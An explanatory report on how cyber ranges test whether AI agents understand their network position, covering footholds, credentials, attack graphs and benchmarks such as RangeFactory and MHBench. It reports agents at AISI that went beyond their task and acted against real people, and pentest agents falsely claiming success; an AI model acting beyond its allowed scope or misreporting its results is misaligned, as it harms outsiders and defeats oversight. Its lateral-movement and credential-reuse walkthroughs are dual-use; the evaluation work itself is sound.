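# Cyber-range tests of whether AI agents understand their network position and can act on it

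## What a cyber range is and what it asks of an AI agent

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where people or software can safely carry out attacks while others watch. The oldest use of ranges is training people. In NATO's 2026 Cyber Coalition exercise, run from a range in Tallinn, about 1,800 soldiers and civilians spent seven days defending digital versions of their own countries' infrastructure, most of them remotely, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026). *ARENA* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, describes how ranges have also become programmable, so that software can now play the attacker.

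More recently, evaluators have used cyber ranges to test AI by putting a language-model agent in the attacker's place. The agent consists of a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and a program that executes the commands the model writes and feeds the output back to it. The evaluators watch whether the agent works out where it is in the network, what its accounts allow and which machines it can reach next, and whether it can act on that information.

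Governments, companies and universities ran tests of AI cyber skills in 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its own ranges and publishes what models do in them. It worked with its American counterpart, CAISI, on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a test of exploit writing. Irregular, a private testing laboratory, works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* lists network attack simulation among the areas it tests. Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University released eight ranges with 156 internal hosts in *AgentCyberRange* (2026). In *RangeFactory* (2026), Jiang, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, automatically generated 1,148 ranges from 287 distinct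 attack routes. AI laboratories also test their own models. OpenAI assesses its models against a framework whose "Critical" cyber level includes devising and executing a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

### The network, by way of an office

In a hypothetical accountancy firm of forty people, every computer on the network is a host, including the PC at reception, the finance manager's PC, the file server, the payroll server and the machine that runs the public website. The firm's technician has divided the hosts into subnets, which are blocks of neighbouring addresses, with the staff PCs in one, the internal servers in a second and the website machine in a third. Hosts in the same subnet can normally contact each other directly, but traffic between subnets passes through a firewall, a device that allows or blocks connections according to a list of rules. The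 firm's rules let all staff open files on the file server, let only the finance manager's PC contact the payroll server, and let connections from the internet reach only the website machine.

A service is a program on a host that waits for connections, such as a file share or a login page. Reachability is the set of services a machine can contact under the network's rules, and it differs between machines. For example, the finance manager's PC can contact the payroll service, but the PC at reception cannot.

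An account is an identity under which a person or program acts, and a credential proves the right to use it, such as a password or key file. Privilege is what the account is allowed to do. For example, the receptionist's account can read the shared folders and print, while the technician's can install software and open every file on any staff PC. Many offices keep their accounts in one central directory, called a domain, so that a single account works on many hosts and a domain administrator controls all of those hosts.

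An attacker can be able to reach a machine without having the privileges to use it, or the reverse. An intruder on the finance manager's PC may be able to contact the payroll server but have no login for it, while someone at reception who has found the payroll password cannot use it because the firewall drops the connection. To capture this distinction, the formal model behind Jiang and colleagues' ranges separately records the host each attacker capability applies to, the account that holds it and the part of the network it extends to.

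Suppose an intruder controls the reception PC under the receptionist's account. That machine and account together make a foothold. The intruder finds the technician's password in a note in a shared folder and uses it to log in to the finance manager's PC. This is lateral movement, the use of one foothold to gain another on a different machine, and each successful move is a hop. The finance manager's PC may hold nothing worth stealing, but it matters because one firewall rule lets it contact the payroll server. An intruder who has not noticed this has no reason to prefer it to the thirty others. Jiang and colleagues call a range multi-hop if it makes an attacker use earlier footholds to reach targets in separate parts of the network.

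### A run from start to finish

To set up a run, researchers choose a model and a harness, the program that executes the model's commands. Liu and colleagues paired each model with its maker's own harness where one existed (GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex, for instance), so their scores reflect both the model and the harness. Jiang and colleagues ran all four of their models through one common interface, which makes the models easier to compare but may understate the ability of a model that does better with its own harness.

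The agent then gets a starting machine, often one running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. Liu and colleagues gave every agent the same environment, with some extra tools and short instructions for using them. The evaluator states an objective, such as gaining administrator control of a particular server, and provides as much task information as the test's design requires. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the agent receives the address of the entry point or its subnet and, if needed, a login for its own machine. It gets no map of the network and no credentials for anything inside it.

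From there the agent works in a loop of observing, planning and acting. On the accountancy network, it might spend its first turns finding out which hosts respond, the next reading whatever its current account can open, and later ones trying a credential somewhere new. The loop runs until the agent reaches the objective, gives up or exhausts its budget.

Budgets vary widely. Jiang and colleagues allowed 300 turns and one hour, and Liu and colleagues allowed 500 steps and two hours on their network ranges. AISI measures its budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. On the institute's newer Zero Energy range, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's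 *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The budget affects what a failure shows. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the 100-million-token limit, so a failed attempt there shows only that the model did not finish within that limit. A failure after one hour is even weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability.

Finally, a separate program, the verifier, checks the result. Jiang and colleagues placed a private objective on each vulnerable machine along the route, so the verifier could record how far the agent got and whether it finished. Liu and colleagues' verifier checked for markers on each host, and for tasks that required administrator control it checked a folder reserved for the administrator. An agent that broke in as an ordinary user therefore earned no credit for full control.

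Evaluators have good reason to check an agent's claim of success. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source agents for penetration testing, the authorised simulation of an attack, on a common set of challenges. Eight reported a false success at least once, for example by mistaking encoded text for the secret they were looking for. Switching the underlying model to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem.

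The evaluator, not the verifier, must decide how to count a run that ended for some other reason. Both teams separated infrastructure faults from the agent's own failures, but they treated refusals differently. Jiang and colleagues counted a model's refusal to continue as a failure, whereas Liu and colleagues excluded 12 refused runs from Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on the network ranges. The two sets of percentages are therefore not directly comparable, because counting refusals as failures measures what a model will do when asked, while excluding them measures what it can do when it tries.

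### Why evaluators moved on from capture-the-flag tasks

AISI's first automated cyber tests barely involved a network. They were capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), short security exercises, usually on one or a few machines, in which a player scores by returning a hidden string, the flag, from a vulnerable server. Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) explained the choice in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk published that February. In 2023, AISI often had only a short time with a new model before its release, so it wanted tests that a program could grade, and a program can grade a CTF by comparing two strings. Public CTFs also come with a ready-made human baseline, because many people have already attempted them. The drawback is that players publish their solutions.

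By early 2025, Ghanem had several complaints about how people built CTFs. The networks were flat, typically with at best a handful of containers (lightweight isolated environments) that were all visible to one another, so one quick scan revealed the whole layout. The targets were almost all Linux servers, which left out Windows and much else that a corporate network contains. CTFs rarely included substantial false leads or required patient reconnaissance, which Ghanem thought was partly because human players would find it boring. Scoring by string match recorded only success or failure, not how far a failed attempt had got or whether the agent could use its access to cause some effect, such as carrying data out of the network. He also found hardly any CTFs with good defensive monitoring, and said that the ability to avoid getting caught was probably the first thing he would want to check.

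Ghanem granted that a designer could fix each of these faults and still have a CTF, for example by adding a monitor or some decoy hosts. But he argued that, with so much to add, AISI did better to build from scratch a network resembling the systems it worried about.

The ranges already on the market did not suit AISI either. Those for human trainees tended to steer the player towards a single weakness, and others were designed for an earlier generation of AI that learned by trial and error. Ghanem suspected that good ranges were scarce because the people able to build them were busy defending real networks. AISI instead ran virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own operating system) on its own physical servers, which let it mix operating systems and control exactly which hosts could contact each other. Ghanem had doubts about generating ranges automatically from a stock of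 parts. He said that in a good range, a document on one machine may reveal something about another part of the network, and that this sort of coherence is hard to generate automatically.

Of these complaints, the one about flat networks bears most directly on whether an agent understands its position. If every machine can contact every other, a second foothold gives the agent access to no new services, and an agent that ignores its position loses little. The complaint about strings needs more qualification. The private objectives and markers in the 2026 ranges are similar to flags, but the evaluators place them differently. A marker on a machine that the agent can reach only through two others does test movement, and a series of markers along the way shows where the agent stopped. Neither shows whether the agent could have caused a real-world effect, so that part of Ghanem's objection still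 holds.

Ghanem's talk describes the field in February 2025, and advances in models have since changed the case for ranges. On AISI's expert-level CTFs, which no model could complete before April 2025, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. AISI noted that even these tasks test skills only in isolation. Designers have also acted on several of the complaints. In the Fudan ranges, network rules prevent the agent from scanning every host directly, 113 of the 156 hosts lie off the attack route, and some ranges include defensive software or a simulated defender. But in April 2026 AISI's own ranges still had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, although detection had been Ghanem's first concern.

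### Starting inside

In AISI's ranges, Ghanem said, the attacker starts out having just gained access, which security testers call assumed breach. He was answering a listener's question about attacks that get users to divulge their credentials. He said there are plenty of ways to gain access, and AISI was interested in whether the agent can then find its way around the network and use that access to get more.

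If an agent starts outside the network and fails to get in, the run provides no evidence of how it would have behaved further in. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, agents first have to take over an entry machine. The best model failed there in about 26% of its runs, even with the weaknesses named in advance. Assumed breach avoids this problem by starting the agent inside, but the result then holds only for an attacker who has already gained access. AISI therefore limited its finding on Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended systems to which the attacker already has network access.

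An agent that starts inside a network may or may not have login credentials. A laptop plugged into a meeting-room socket at the accountancy firm can contact some internal services but has no account on any of them, while the reception PC comes with the receptionist's login. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that two OpenAI models accidentally began AISI's Zero Energy range in a position similar to the laptop's, because a misconfiguration let them reach internal systems without giving them credentials. Mathur adds that AISI now plans to test outside and inside starts separately.

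An agent's access to a network is also separate from its knowledge of it. An agent can start inside without knowing the layout, or start outside with a complete map. Penetration testers call a test black-box if they know nothing about the system's interior, white-box if they have its full documentation, and grey-box if their knowledge is somewhere in between. Peng and colleagues associate grey-box tests with simulated insiders.

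### What makes the test constrained

All these tests are deliberately constrained. The networks are small, with 15 to 23 hosts in each of the Fudan ranges and roughly 7 to 50 visible hosts in those of Jiang and colleagues. The agent starts with limited access and works towards a defined objective that a program can check. The agent also has fixed boundaries, the most important being the one between the range and the internet.

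Constraints of this kind help an evaluator interpret a failure. If the agent at the accountancy firm never reaches the payroll server on a real network, there may have been no route to it. In a range, the designer can plant a route, which is a sequence of weaknesses that makes the range solvable. Once someone has tested that route, the evaluator can rule out a missing route as the reason for the failure. Jiang and colleagues include a range in their benchmark only after an agent with written guidance has completed it from end to end. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses attack trees, diagrams that record what each step depends on, so that evaluators can follow a model's behaviour through a known set of situations.

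Boundaries also protect people outside the test. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents it had given internet access for a cyber evaluation had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, by the start of October, was ready to resume most of its evaluation work with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of runs. AISI had granted the access to match the tools an attacker would have, so the tighter controls make the tests safer but somewhat less realistic.

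## Network position: what there is for an agent to know

An evaluator needs a written description of an agent's network position before judging whether the agent has worked it out. The agent's address is only a small part of that position. At the accountancy firm, an intruder who copies the technician's password from a shared folder can now do something new, even though the intruder is still on the same machine and no firewall rule has changed.

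Jiang and colleagues give a compact description in an appendix to their RangeFactory paper of August 2026. They treat the attacker's situation as a state with four parts, Σ = ⟨H, K, Q, R⟩:

- H is the set of footholds the attacker has established.
- K is the set of verified capabilities, meaning things that a test has confirmed the attacker can do on a particular machine under a particular account.
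- Q is the set of credentials and other useful items available to the attacker.
- R is the set of services the attacker can reach from those footholds under the network's rules.

K draws on a fixed list of six capabilities: running commands, reading files, writing files, opening connections from a machine's own networks, obtaining a stored credential, and logging in with one.

Jiang and colleagues devised this state for building networks. Their software chains vulnerable machines into a route and uses the state to check that an attacker who has reached one point in the route could attack the next machine. For that check, a credential only has to be available to the attacker. An evaluator also needs to know whether the agent has taken it, so in the example below a credential enters Q only once the agent has read it.

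R, by contrast, contains every service the rules allow the agent to contact, including those it has not discovered, so the agent's own picture of R can be incomplete. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, three times in the Singapore Armed Forces' cyber range, on a 46-host network built for a defence exercise. The agent gained a foothold in every run but then scanned only one internal subnet, which limited the targets it could find, and it never attempted lateral movement. The underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

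### Machine, account and network

When an attacker can run commands on one machine under one account, Jiang and colleagues' software infers only that the attacker can read the files that account may read on that machine, and can open connections to the networks attached to that machine, within the rules. It does not infer that the attacker holds any other credential or can log in anywhere else.

Security researchers drew these distinctions long before anyone tested language models. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) presents a program that works out what an attacker could do across a network. The program records accounts separately for each machine, so an administrator with full control of the web server does not necessarily have any control of the other servers. Its rule for network access is that an attacker who can run code on a host, under any account, can contact any service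 on another host that the network lets the first host contact. The receptionist and the technician can therefore reach the same services when they sit at the same PC.

Another rule in the same program covers an attacker who already has some access to a machine and gains a stronger account there. This changes H without a hop. The agent can now read more files on that machine, but it can't contact any new services.

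Some moves depend on both the machine and the account. Ou and colleagues give the example of a file server that shares its files with particular client machines. To reach the files, an attacker needs administrator control of one of those clients and a permitted connection from it to the server. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) lists four conditions for copying files between two machines with an old copying program: the first machine has the program, the attacker can run commands there, the network connects the two machines, and the second machine trusts the first. Because the second machine trusts a specific machine, the attacker can't meet that last condition by using a more powerful account on a different one.

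A Windows domain complicates this because one account can have different privileges on different hosts. The evaluator has to record where each credential works and what it allows there. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that their ranges cover Windows domains, so they have not yet applied the four-part state to this case.

### A worked example

The example network has five machines. The agent starts on a workstation, W, under the account "clerk". From W it can reach a file server, F, and a decoy, X, an old server with nothing useful on it. Clerk may log in to both. F stores the credential for a second account, "ops", in a file that clerk can open. J is a jump host, a machine that administrators go through to reach more sensitive ones. It accepts ops only from F, and it stores the credential for a third account, "dba". The objective is a database server, D, which accepts dba only from J. The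 network's rules block every other connection.

| Move | H: footholds | Q: credentials | R: reachable services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | W as clerk | clerk | from W: F, X |
| 1. Log in to F from W as clerk | W as clerk, F as clerk | clerk | from W: F, X; from F: J |
| 2. Read the ops credential on F | W as clerk, F as clerk | clerk, ops | from W: F, X; from F: J |
| 3. Log in to J from F as ops | W as clerk, F as clerk, J as ops | clerk, ops | from W: F, X; from F: J; from J: D |
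| 4. Read the dba credential on J | W as clerk, F as clerk, J as ops | clerk, ops, dba | from W: F, X; from F: J; from J: D |
| 5. Log in to D from J as dba | W as clerk, F as clerk, J as ops, D as dba | clerk, ops, dba | from W: F, X; from F: J; from J: D |

The route takes five moves but only three hops, because reading a credential changes only Q, not H or R. Logging in to X would add a foothold to H but nothing to Q or R, so the number of machines an agent controls is a poor measure of its progress.

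The table leaves out K because every login in this example lets the agent run commands under the account it used. K would matter if F were a plain file share, where clerk could open files but not run anything. The agent could still read the ops credential, but because only F can contact J, it would have nowhere to use it. Jiang and colleagues' check would reject this route, because being able to read files does not satisfy a requirement for a connection from inside the network.

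The table also lists reachable services separately for each machine. A single pooled list after move 1 would be "F, X, J", and an agent that remembered only that list would have no reason to try J from F rather than from W.

Suppose the agent has read the ops credential, returns to W and tries to log in to J from there. The credential is correct, but the network drops the connection because it comes from the wrong machine, so J never checks the password. If the agent instead tries to log in from F as clerk, the request reaches J, which rejects it because the account is wrong.

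The two errors need different remedies. The agent on W has to go back to F, while the agent using clerk has to switch accounts. An agent that mistakes the dropped connection for a bad password may discard ops and search for a credential it already holds. If it mistakes the rejected login for a blocked path, it may leave the only machine from which it can reach J. The failures look different here only because the network enforces the restriction. If J checked where each login came from, both attempts might end in the same rejection, and the agent would have to find the cause by changing the machine and the account one at a time.

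Some systems record less than the four-part state. AEGIS, which Tung and colleagues built to plan attack routes for training exercises, records only which machines the attacker has a command line on and whether it has administrator privileges on each. On the example network, this record would be the same before and after move 2, even though the agent has just found the credential it needs. AEGIS compensates with a routine that tries the credentials it has found on the services it can reach. The example has three credentials and four permitted connections, so trying all twelve combinations would take little effort, and the agent would never need to know what a credential was for. Tung and colleagues expect that adding credentials, permissions and trust relationships to the state would make their search more efficient.

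### Technique, situation awareness and self-awareness

An agent that knows how to log in to a server could still make either error in the example. Knowledge of security techniques is general, while network position consists of facts about one network at one moment. MulVAL has 24 reasoning rules that describe kinds of attack and how access spreads, and these seldom need changing. It stores separately which programs run on each machine, who has accounts where and which connections the network permits. A model can learn the equivalent of the rules from textbooks, but it has to find out on the spot that J accepts ops only from F, unless its training data included this network or a close copy.

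Irregular makes a related distinction in describing its scenario-based tests. It argues that lateral movement requires continuous awareness of the network's layout, the scope of each credential and the limits of each privilege, which it contrasts with "static technical proficiency". The two are harder to separate in a running test. An agent may fail because it lacks the skill to get into J, even though it knows J comes next, or because it doesn't know where it is in the network, and the final score alone does not show which.

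Situation awareness, also called situational awareness, is a more closely related concept. Human factors researcher Mica Endsley formally defined it in 1995, in a field that had grown mainly out of aviation. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* restates her definition as the perception of elements in the environment, the comprehension of their meaning and the projection of their likely future status. On the example network, perception is noticing the ops credential in a file on F. Comprehension is working out that the credential opens J, and only from F. Projection is expecting that a login to J will make D reachable.

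Situation awareness includes knowing one's network position, but Endsley's concept also covers anything else in a changing environment that bears on the operator's goals. For example, a defender's suspicion of the ops account would be part of the agent's situation, but the four parts of the state don't include it. Irregular does include the risk of detection among the things an agent must track. In a range without defenders or other scheduled changes, the network changes only when the agent acts, so projection only means predicting the results of its own actions.

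AI safety researchers often use "situational awareness" in another sense, to mean a model's knowledge that it is an AI and whether someone is testing it. An agent can have this knowledge without understanding its network position, and the reverse is also possible. For example, an agent may correctly conclude that it is in a test and still try to reach ops from W. Another may follow the route without a mistake while believing the range is a real company.

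### Attack graphs: the designer's map

Someone who knows the whole network can draw the positions an attacker could reach and the moves between them. This drawing is called an attack graph. Phillips and Swiler introduced the term in 1998, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013). In their version, each node is a possible state of the system during an attack, and each edge is a change that an attacker's action causes. In *A graph-based network-vulnerability analysis system*, Swiler lists the inputs a program needs to generate the graph: a database of common attacks broken into small steps, the network's configuration and layout, and a profile of the attacker.

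Without the decoy, the graph of the example network is a line of six states, one for each row of the table. The decoy doubles this to twelve, because at every stage the agent may or may not have logged in to X. With ten such decoys, there would be 6,144 states, but the route to D would stay the same length.

Real attack graphs had the same problem. Ammann and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a program took two hours to analyse a network of five hosts and eight attack steps, and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. They proposed making each node a single fact, such as "the attacker has a foothold on F", instead of a complete state. By their count, the same network would then need at most 229 nodes. In the example with ten decoys, the agent has only 15 facts to gain: three footholds and two credentials along the route, plus a foothold on each decoy.

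Ammann and colleagues then sort the facts into layers by the fewest steps needed to gain them. In the example, the footholds on F and X are in layer 1, the ops credential is in layer 2 and the foothold on D is in layer 5. A designer can use these layers to see how far an agent still has to go.

This efficiency depends on monotonicity, the assumption that attackers never lose anything they have gained. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015), a paper on graphs that attach probabilities to an attacker's steps, describes the assumption as reasonable in most cases but not always applicable.

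Researchers define nodes differently. In *SPEAR* (2025), a node is a configuration that a host can take, with attributes such as its software and whether the attacker has access to it. Edges are possible network connections. This lets a defender examine the effects of a configuration change on security and connectivity together.

An agent in a range starts without such a map. From W, it can discover F and X, but J and D do not respond. It does not know how many moves remain or that X leads nowhere, so logging in to X once does not show that it has misunderstood its position. The agent may also discover things that are missing from the designer's graph. In Jiang and colleagues' ranges, the agent can see the background machines on the network, but the attack graph contains only the planted route.

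AEGIS works with the designer's view of the network. It has login details for every host, lists the software on each one and tests which connections are open from each host to every other. With this information, it found working routes through the 46-host network where OpenHands had stalled. AEGIS also used a different model and a more elaborate search than OpenHands, so the comparison does not show how much the information alone contributed.

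The designer's map can be wrong too. Jiang and colleagues had 150 of their accepted ranges audited, and in eight the recorded access conditions and capabilities did not match what happened in the attack. They also note that one working route does not rule out others. An agent that reaches D by a route missing from the designer's map may have understood the network better than the designer did.

### Expired credentials, tunnels and lucky guesses

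If an administrator changes the ops password after the agent has copied it, the agent's copy no longer opens anything. Position depends on what the agent can do at a given moment, so the old password should drop out of Q as soon as it stops working, whether or not the agent has noticed. Until the agent tries the password again, it may hold an outdated belief about its position. If it already has a foothold on J, that foothold may survive the change, even though the agent could not get back in if it lost it.

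A graph that assumes monotonicity cannot represent this. Ammann and colleagues assume that a condition, once satisfied, stays satisfied, and they explicitly exclude cases where defenders catch an attacker and prevent further progress. Agents can also lose footholds. In tests by Tung and colleagues, OpenHands lost its connection to a compromised machine eight times over three runs. Each time, it repeated the same break-in and resumed exploring, though the researchers would have expected a skilled human to secure a stable connection first. If credentials can expire or connections can drop, an evaluator therefore needs to record the state at each point in the run, not just everything the agent ever gained.

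A tunnel relays traffic through an intermediate machine, so an agent that controls F could route connections from W through F, and they would reach J as connections from F. No firewall rule has changed, and J was already reachable from one of the agent's footholds, so a pooled list of services would stay the same. But a separate list for each machine would show J as reachable from W while the tunnel lasts.

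The machine-by-machine list is the better record, because using ops from W is no longer a mistake. The machine from which the connection reaches J is what counts. An evaluator who looked only at where the agent entered the command would penalise it for understanding the network well. Ammann and colleagues discuss this kind of relay as a possible exception to monotonicity, because it occupies a connection point on the intermediate machine that another relay might need. They keep the monotonicity assumption because an attacker can often switch back and forth between the two relays.

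An agent can also be right about its position by luck. Suppose it hasn't yet looked at anything beyond W but assumes there is a jump host behind the file server, because many company networks have one. The belief is true, but nothing the agent has observed on this network supports it.

Jiang and colleagues grade the evidence for each capability in their records. A capability is "verified" if a test confirmed it, "inferred" if an agent only concluded that it existed, and "declared" if it comes from documentation. Their software uses only verified capabilities to connect a route. That makes sense for building a range that has to work, but it is too strict a standard for what an agent knows. An agent that finds a network diagram on F and concludes that J accepts connections from F has good reason to believe this before testing anything.

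A better requirement is that the belief rests on something the agent observed on this network or read in its briefing, and the guess does not meet it. If the designer moved the jump host behind X and updated the diagram, an agent that relied on the diagram would change its plan, while one that relied on the guess would keep looking for J from F.

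## Telling understanding apart from success

Suppose a verifier confirms that an agent has reached D, the database server at the end of the example network. It is tempting to infer that the agent understood its network position. That inference needs four premises:

1. The agent really did reach D.
2. Every way of reaching D includes moves that work only from the right machine and under the right account.
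3. The agent made those moves because of what it believed about its position.
4. Those beliefs rested on something it had observed on this network or read in its briefing.

A sound verifier confirms only that the agent reached D. The range determines whether every route to D depends on network position, and guessable passwords can open one that doesn't. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), Happe and Cito describe an agent that noticed a Game of Thrones theme in a test network's usernames and proposed passwords to match. They considered this a valuable skill, and it may be, since real users also choose guessable passwords. But an agent that guesses correctly gains an account without learning which machine stored the credential.

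The premise about the agent's reasons is harder to establish, because an agent might succeed by luck. Suppose it has logged in to the file server F but has lost track of its session and thinks its commands still run on the workstation W. It scans the network, finds the jump host J and logs in with the ops credential. The login works because the connection comes from F, so the agent reaches J despite being wrong about where it is.

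An agent can get further by following a fixed routine than by luck. Every login on the planned route starts from the newest foothold and uses the newest credential. An agent that always logs in this way and searches the files on each new machine will get from W to D without knowing which machines can reach which, provided it doesn't end up on the decoy X.

An agent can also succeed without knowing which connections the example network permits, by trying every combination of credential, source and target in at most 48 logins. With 50 machines and three credentials, the same method could take about 7,200 logins. But a larger network is an obstacle only if each attempt uses a limited resource or carries a penalty, and a short script can make many attempts in a single turn.

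The last premise excludes agents that remember the answer. If the training data included a write-up of the range, an agent could hold true beliefs about the network and act on them without examining the network. Irregular keeps the tasks in its scenario benchmark private to avoid this.

A success is therefore stronger evidence of understanding when an agent without understanding would rarely succeed. Evaluators can estimate how often one would by running a simple automated attacker on the same range. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested one called Caldera on ten simulated networks. Caldera has a library of over 1,000 actions and uses no language model. Even its most exhaustive strategy made little progress, and it frequently attacked its own machine. This suggests that crude trial and error doesn't work on those networks, though Caldera may also have lacked a technique they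 required.

### Understanding without success

Failure is equally ambiguous, since an agent may know the right move and still carry it out badly. Singer and colleagues examined the logs of language models that issued their own commands on two of the networks. Between 47% and 90% of the tasks the models attempted were irrelevant to the reference solution, though some of these may have been reasonable exploration. Between 6% and 41% of the relevant tasks used faulty commands.

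Peng and colleagues found a similar gap on challenges built around publicly known weaknesses. In about 57% of the runs they sampled, the agent correctly identified the weakness but could not produce a working attack. This shows how much a final score can understate what an agent has worked out, although the challenges did not test network position.

Refusals provide even less evidence about understanding. Singer and colleagues could not test GPT-5 or OpenAI's "o" models because safeguards in the public interface stopped the models from carrying out attacks.

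### Questions about supplied network data

An evaluator can keep faulty commands and lucky moves from affecting the result by giving the model a description of a network and asking questions about it. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, did this with Active Directory, Microsoft's software for running Windows domains. The program BloodHound draws a domain's users, groups and computers as a graph, so an analyst can see how one account's privileges lead to another's.

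In *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024) gave language models 12 of BloodHound's standard queries in plain English, including one for all the groups of high-value targets. The domain data was randomly generated, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They had to extract them from the data themselves, at an average of about 32,000 tokens per question. The researchers treated BloodHound's own output as correct and counted how many items each model's answer shared with it.

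*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes MITRE's evaluation framework, which combines this test with multiple-choice exams and a network simulation. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered over 90% of the exam questions on attack knowledge. The available figures for the Active Directory questions are second-hand. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* reports that Llama 3.1 405B identified 52.5% of high-value targets and scored 35% on a harder question about which vulnerable users had the most privileges. Because the exam and Active Directory scores come from different models, they don't show that models knew attack techniques but could not understand a network.

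Nguyen and Vu, in *Toward Human-Aware Active Directory Defense with Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), reused ten of the questions on five synthetic domains, but had Mixtral 8x7B, a small and old model, write a database query instead of reading the data directly. Extra training on Active Directory examples raised the share of queries that the database could run from 80% to 94%, but the share of correct answers only from 34% to 42%. Before this training, the model sometimes looked for domain administrators by searching for names containing "Domain Admin". That search would miss an account that has the privilege through a group nested inside another group and has nothing in its name to show it. A test of network position should catch this confusion of a label with a privilege.

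The scoring was lenient, though. Nguyen and Vu followed MITRE in counting an answer as correct if it included at least half of the true items. By that rule, a query that returned every object in the domain would pass.

Such questions can show that a model is able to work out a position from complete information. On the example network, an evaluator could supply the firewall rules and account lists and ask where the agent must use ops. A correct answer would not show that the agent could have gathered those facts, or that it would have thought to ask the question during a run.

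MITRE's simulation, CyberLayer, requires the model to act. In one test, the model had to move from one host to another without guidance, and Kouremetis and colleagues counted its actions over 15 runs. Cyber Security News reports 8 steps for Llama 3.1 70B and 34 for Command R+. A low count is evidence that the model didn't simply try every option, but a model following a good routine could also get one.

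### Asking for a map during a run

An evaluator can also interrupt an agent and ask it to write down its position: its footholds, where each credential works, which services each machine can reach, and the observations that support each entry. The evaluator then compares the answer with the range's own records. If the agent lists services without saying which machine can reach them, that gap may cause a mistake a few turns later. Asking for the supporting observations also shows which entries were guesses.

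The question itself may help the agent. Models often do better on multi-step problems when they write out the intermediate steps, and an agent may not realise that J is visible only from F until it has to list services machine by machine. If it later succeeds, that would be partly because it was asked the question.

To avoid this, the evaluator can copy the agent's conversation so far, question the copy, and then discard it. The original agent continues without having seen the question. If the evaluator also questions some agents directly, comparing their success rate with that of the uninterrupted agents shows how much the questioning helped.

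Even a correct map from the copy is limited evidence. It shows what the model could reconstruct from its transcript when asked, but the original agent may never have reconstructed it, or may have had the information and not used it. In many of the runs by Singer and colleagues, a model stopped without requesting further routes, although it had a tool that would have listed them.

### Two networks that differ in one rule

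A paired test relies on the agent's actions rather than its answers to questions. The designer builds two versions of the example network that differ in one firewall rule, so that J accepts ops from F in one version and from X in the other. The ops credential is on F in both.

| J accepts ops from | Correct login after reading ops on F | Logins on the shortest route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F | J from F, as ops | W to F, F to J, J to D |
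| X | X from W, as clerk | W to F, W to X, X to J, J to D |

An agent that always works from its newest foothold does well in the original network but gets stuck in the altered one, where the network drops its connection from F to J. An agent that has memorized the route for one version fails in the other. An agent that chooses between F and X at random is right in both versions of a network a quarter of the time, but it gets five such pairs in a row right only about once in a thousand attempts.

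An agent that tries every option will still reach D in both networks, so the evaluator has to score its moves as well as the outcome. The scoring must also account for what the agent could have known. In the altered network, the agent's first evidence of the new rule may be that J does not respond from F, so one failed attempt from there is reasonable. The evaluator can learn more from whether the agent then keeps ops and looks for another machine to use it from, or discards ops and searches for a different password.

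The altered route also has an extra login, so a lower success rate there might only mean that longer routes are harder. Storing ops on W in both versions fixes this, since the agent then needs three logins either way. A pair like this tests only whether the agent responds to one rule about machines. To learn whether it also keeps track of accounts, the designer would need another pair in which J accepts a different account.

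### Supplying the agent's state: Incalmo and MHBench

An evaluator can check whether agents struggle to track their position by doing the tracking for some of them. If agents given a correct record of their state do much better than agents without one, tracking was probably part of what held the others back. If they do no better, they may have lacked technique or ignored the record.

Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic ran the most detailed experiment of roughly this kind. They tested Incalmo on MHBench, their benchmark of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. They designed ten of the networks by hand, drawing on earlier research and public reports of real breaches, and generated the other 30 with a program. The program created two to four subnets of 7 to 15 hosts, connected them at random and chose 30% of the hosts outside the internet-facing subnet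 as targets. It then planted a route to each target, and a checker confirmed that the routes existed.

The agent must steal key data files in 10 of the 40 networks and gain root access (full administrator control) on key hosts in the other 30. There are no defenders. In the generated networks, connected subnets allow all traffic between them in both directions, so what an agent can reach depends almost entirely on which subnet it is in rather than which machine it is on.

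The language model in Incalmo only plans. It chooses among five high-level actions, which ordinary programs carry out: scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, gain an account with more privileges and copy data out. An environment-state service keeps a structured record of what the system has discovered, updates it after every action and answers the model's queries. An attack-graph service uses that record to suggest routes, and a third service maintains control of captured machines.

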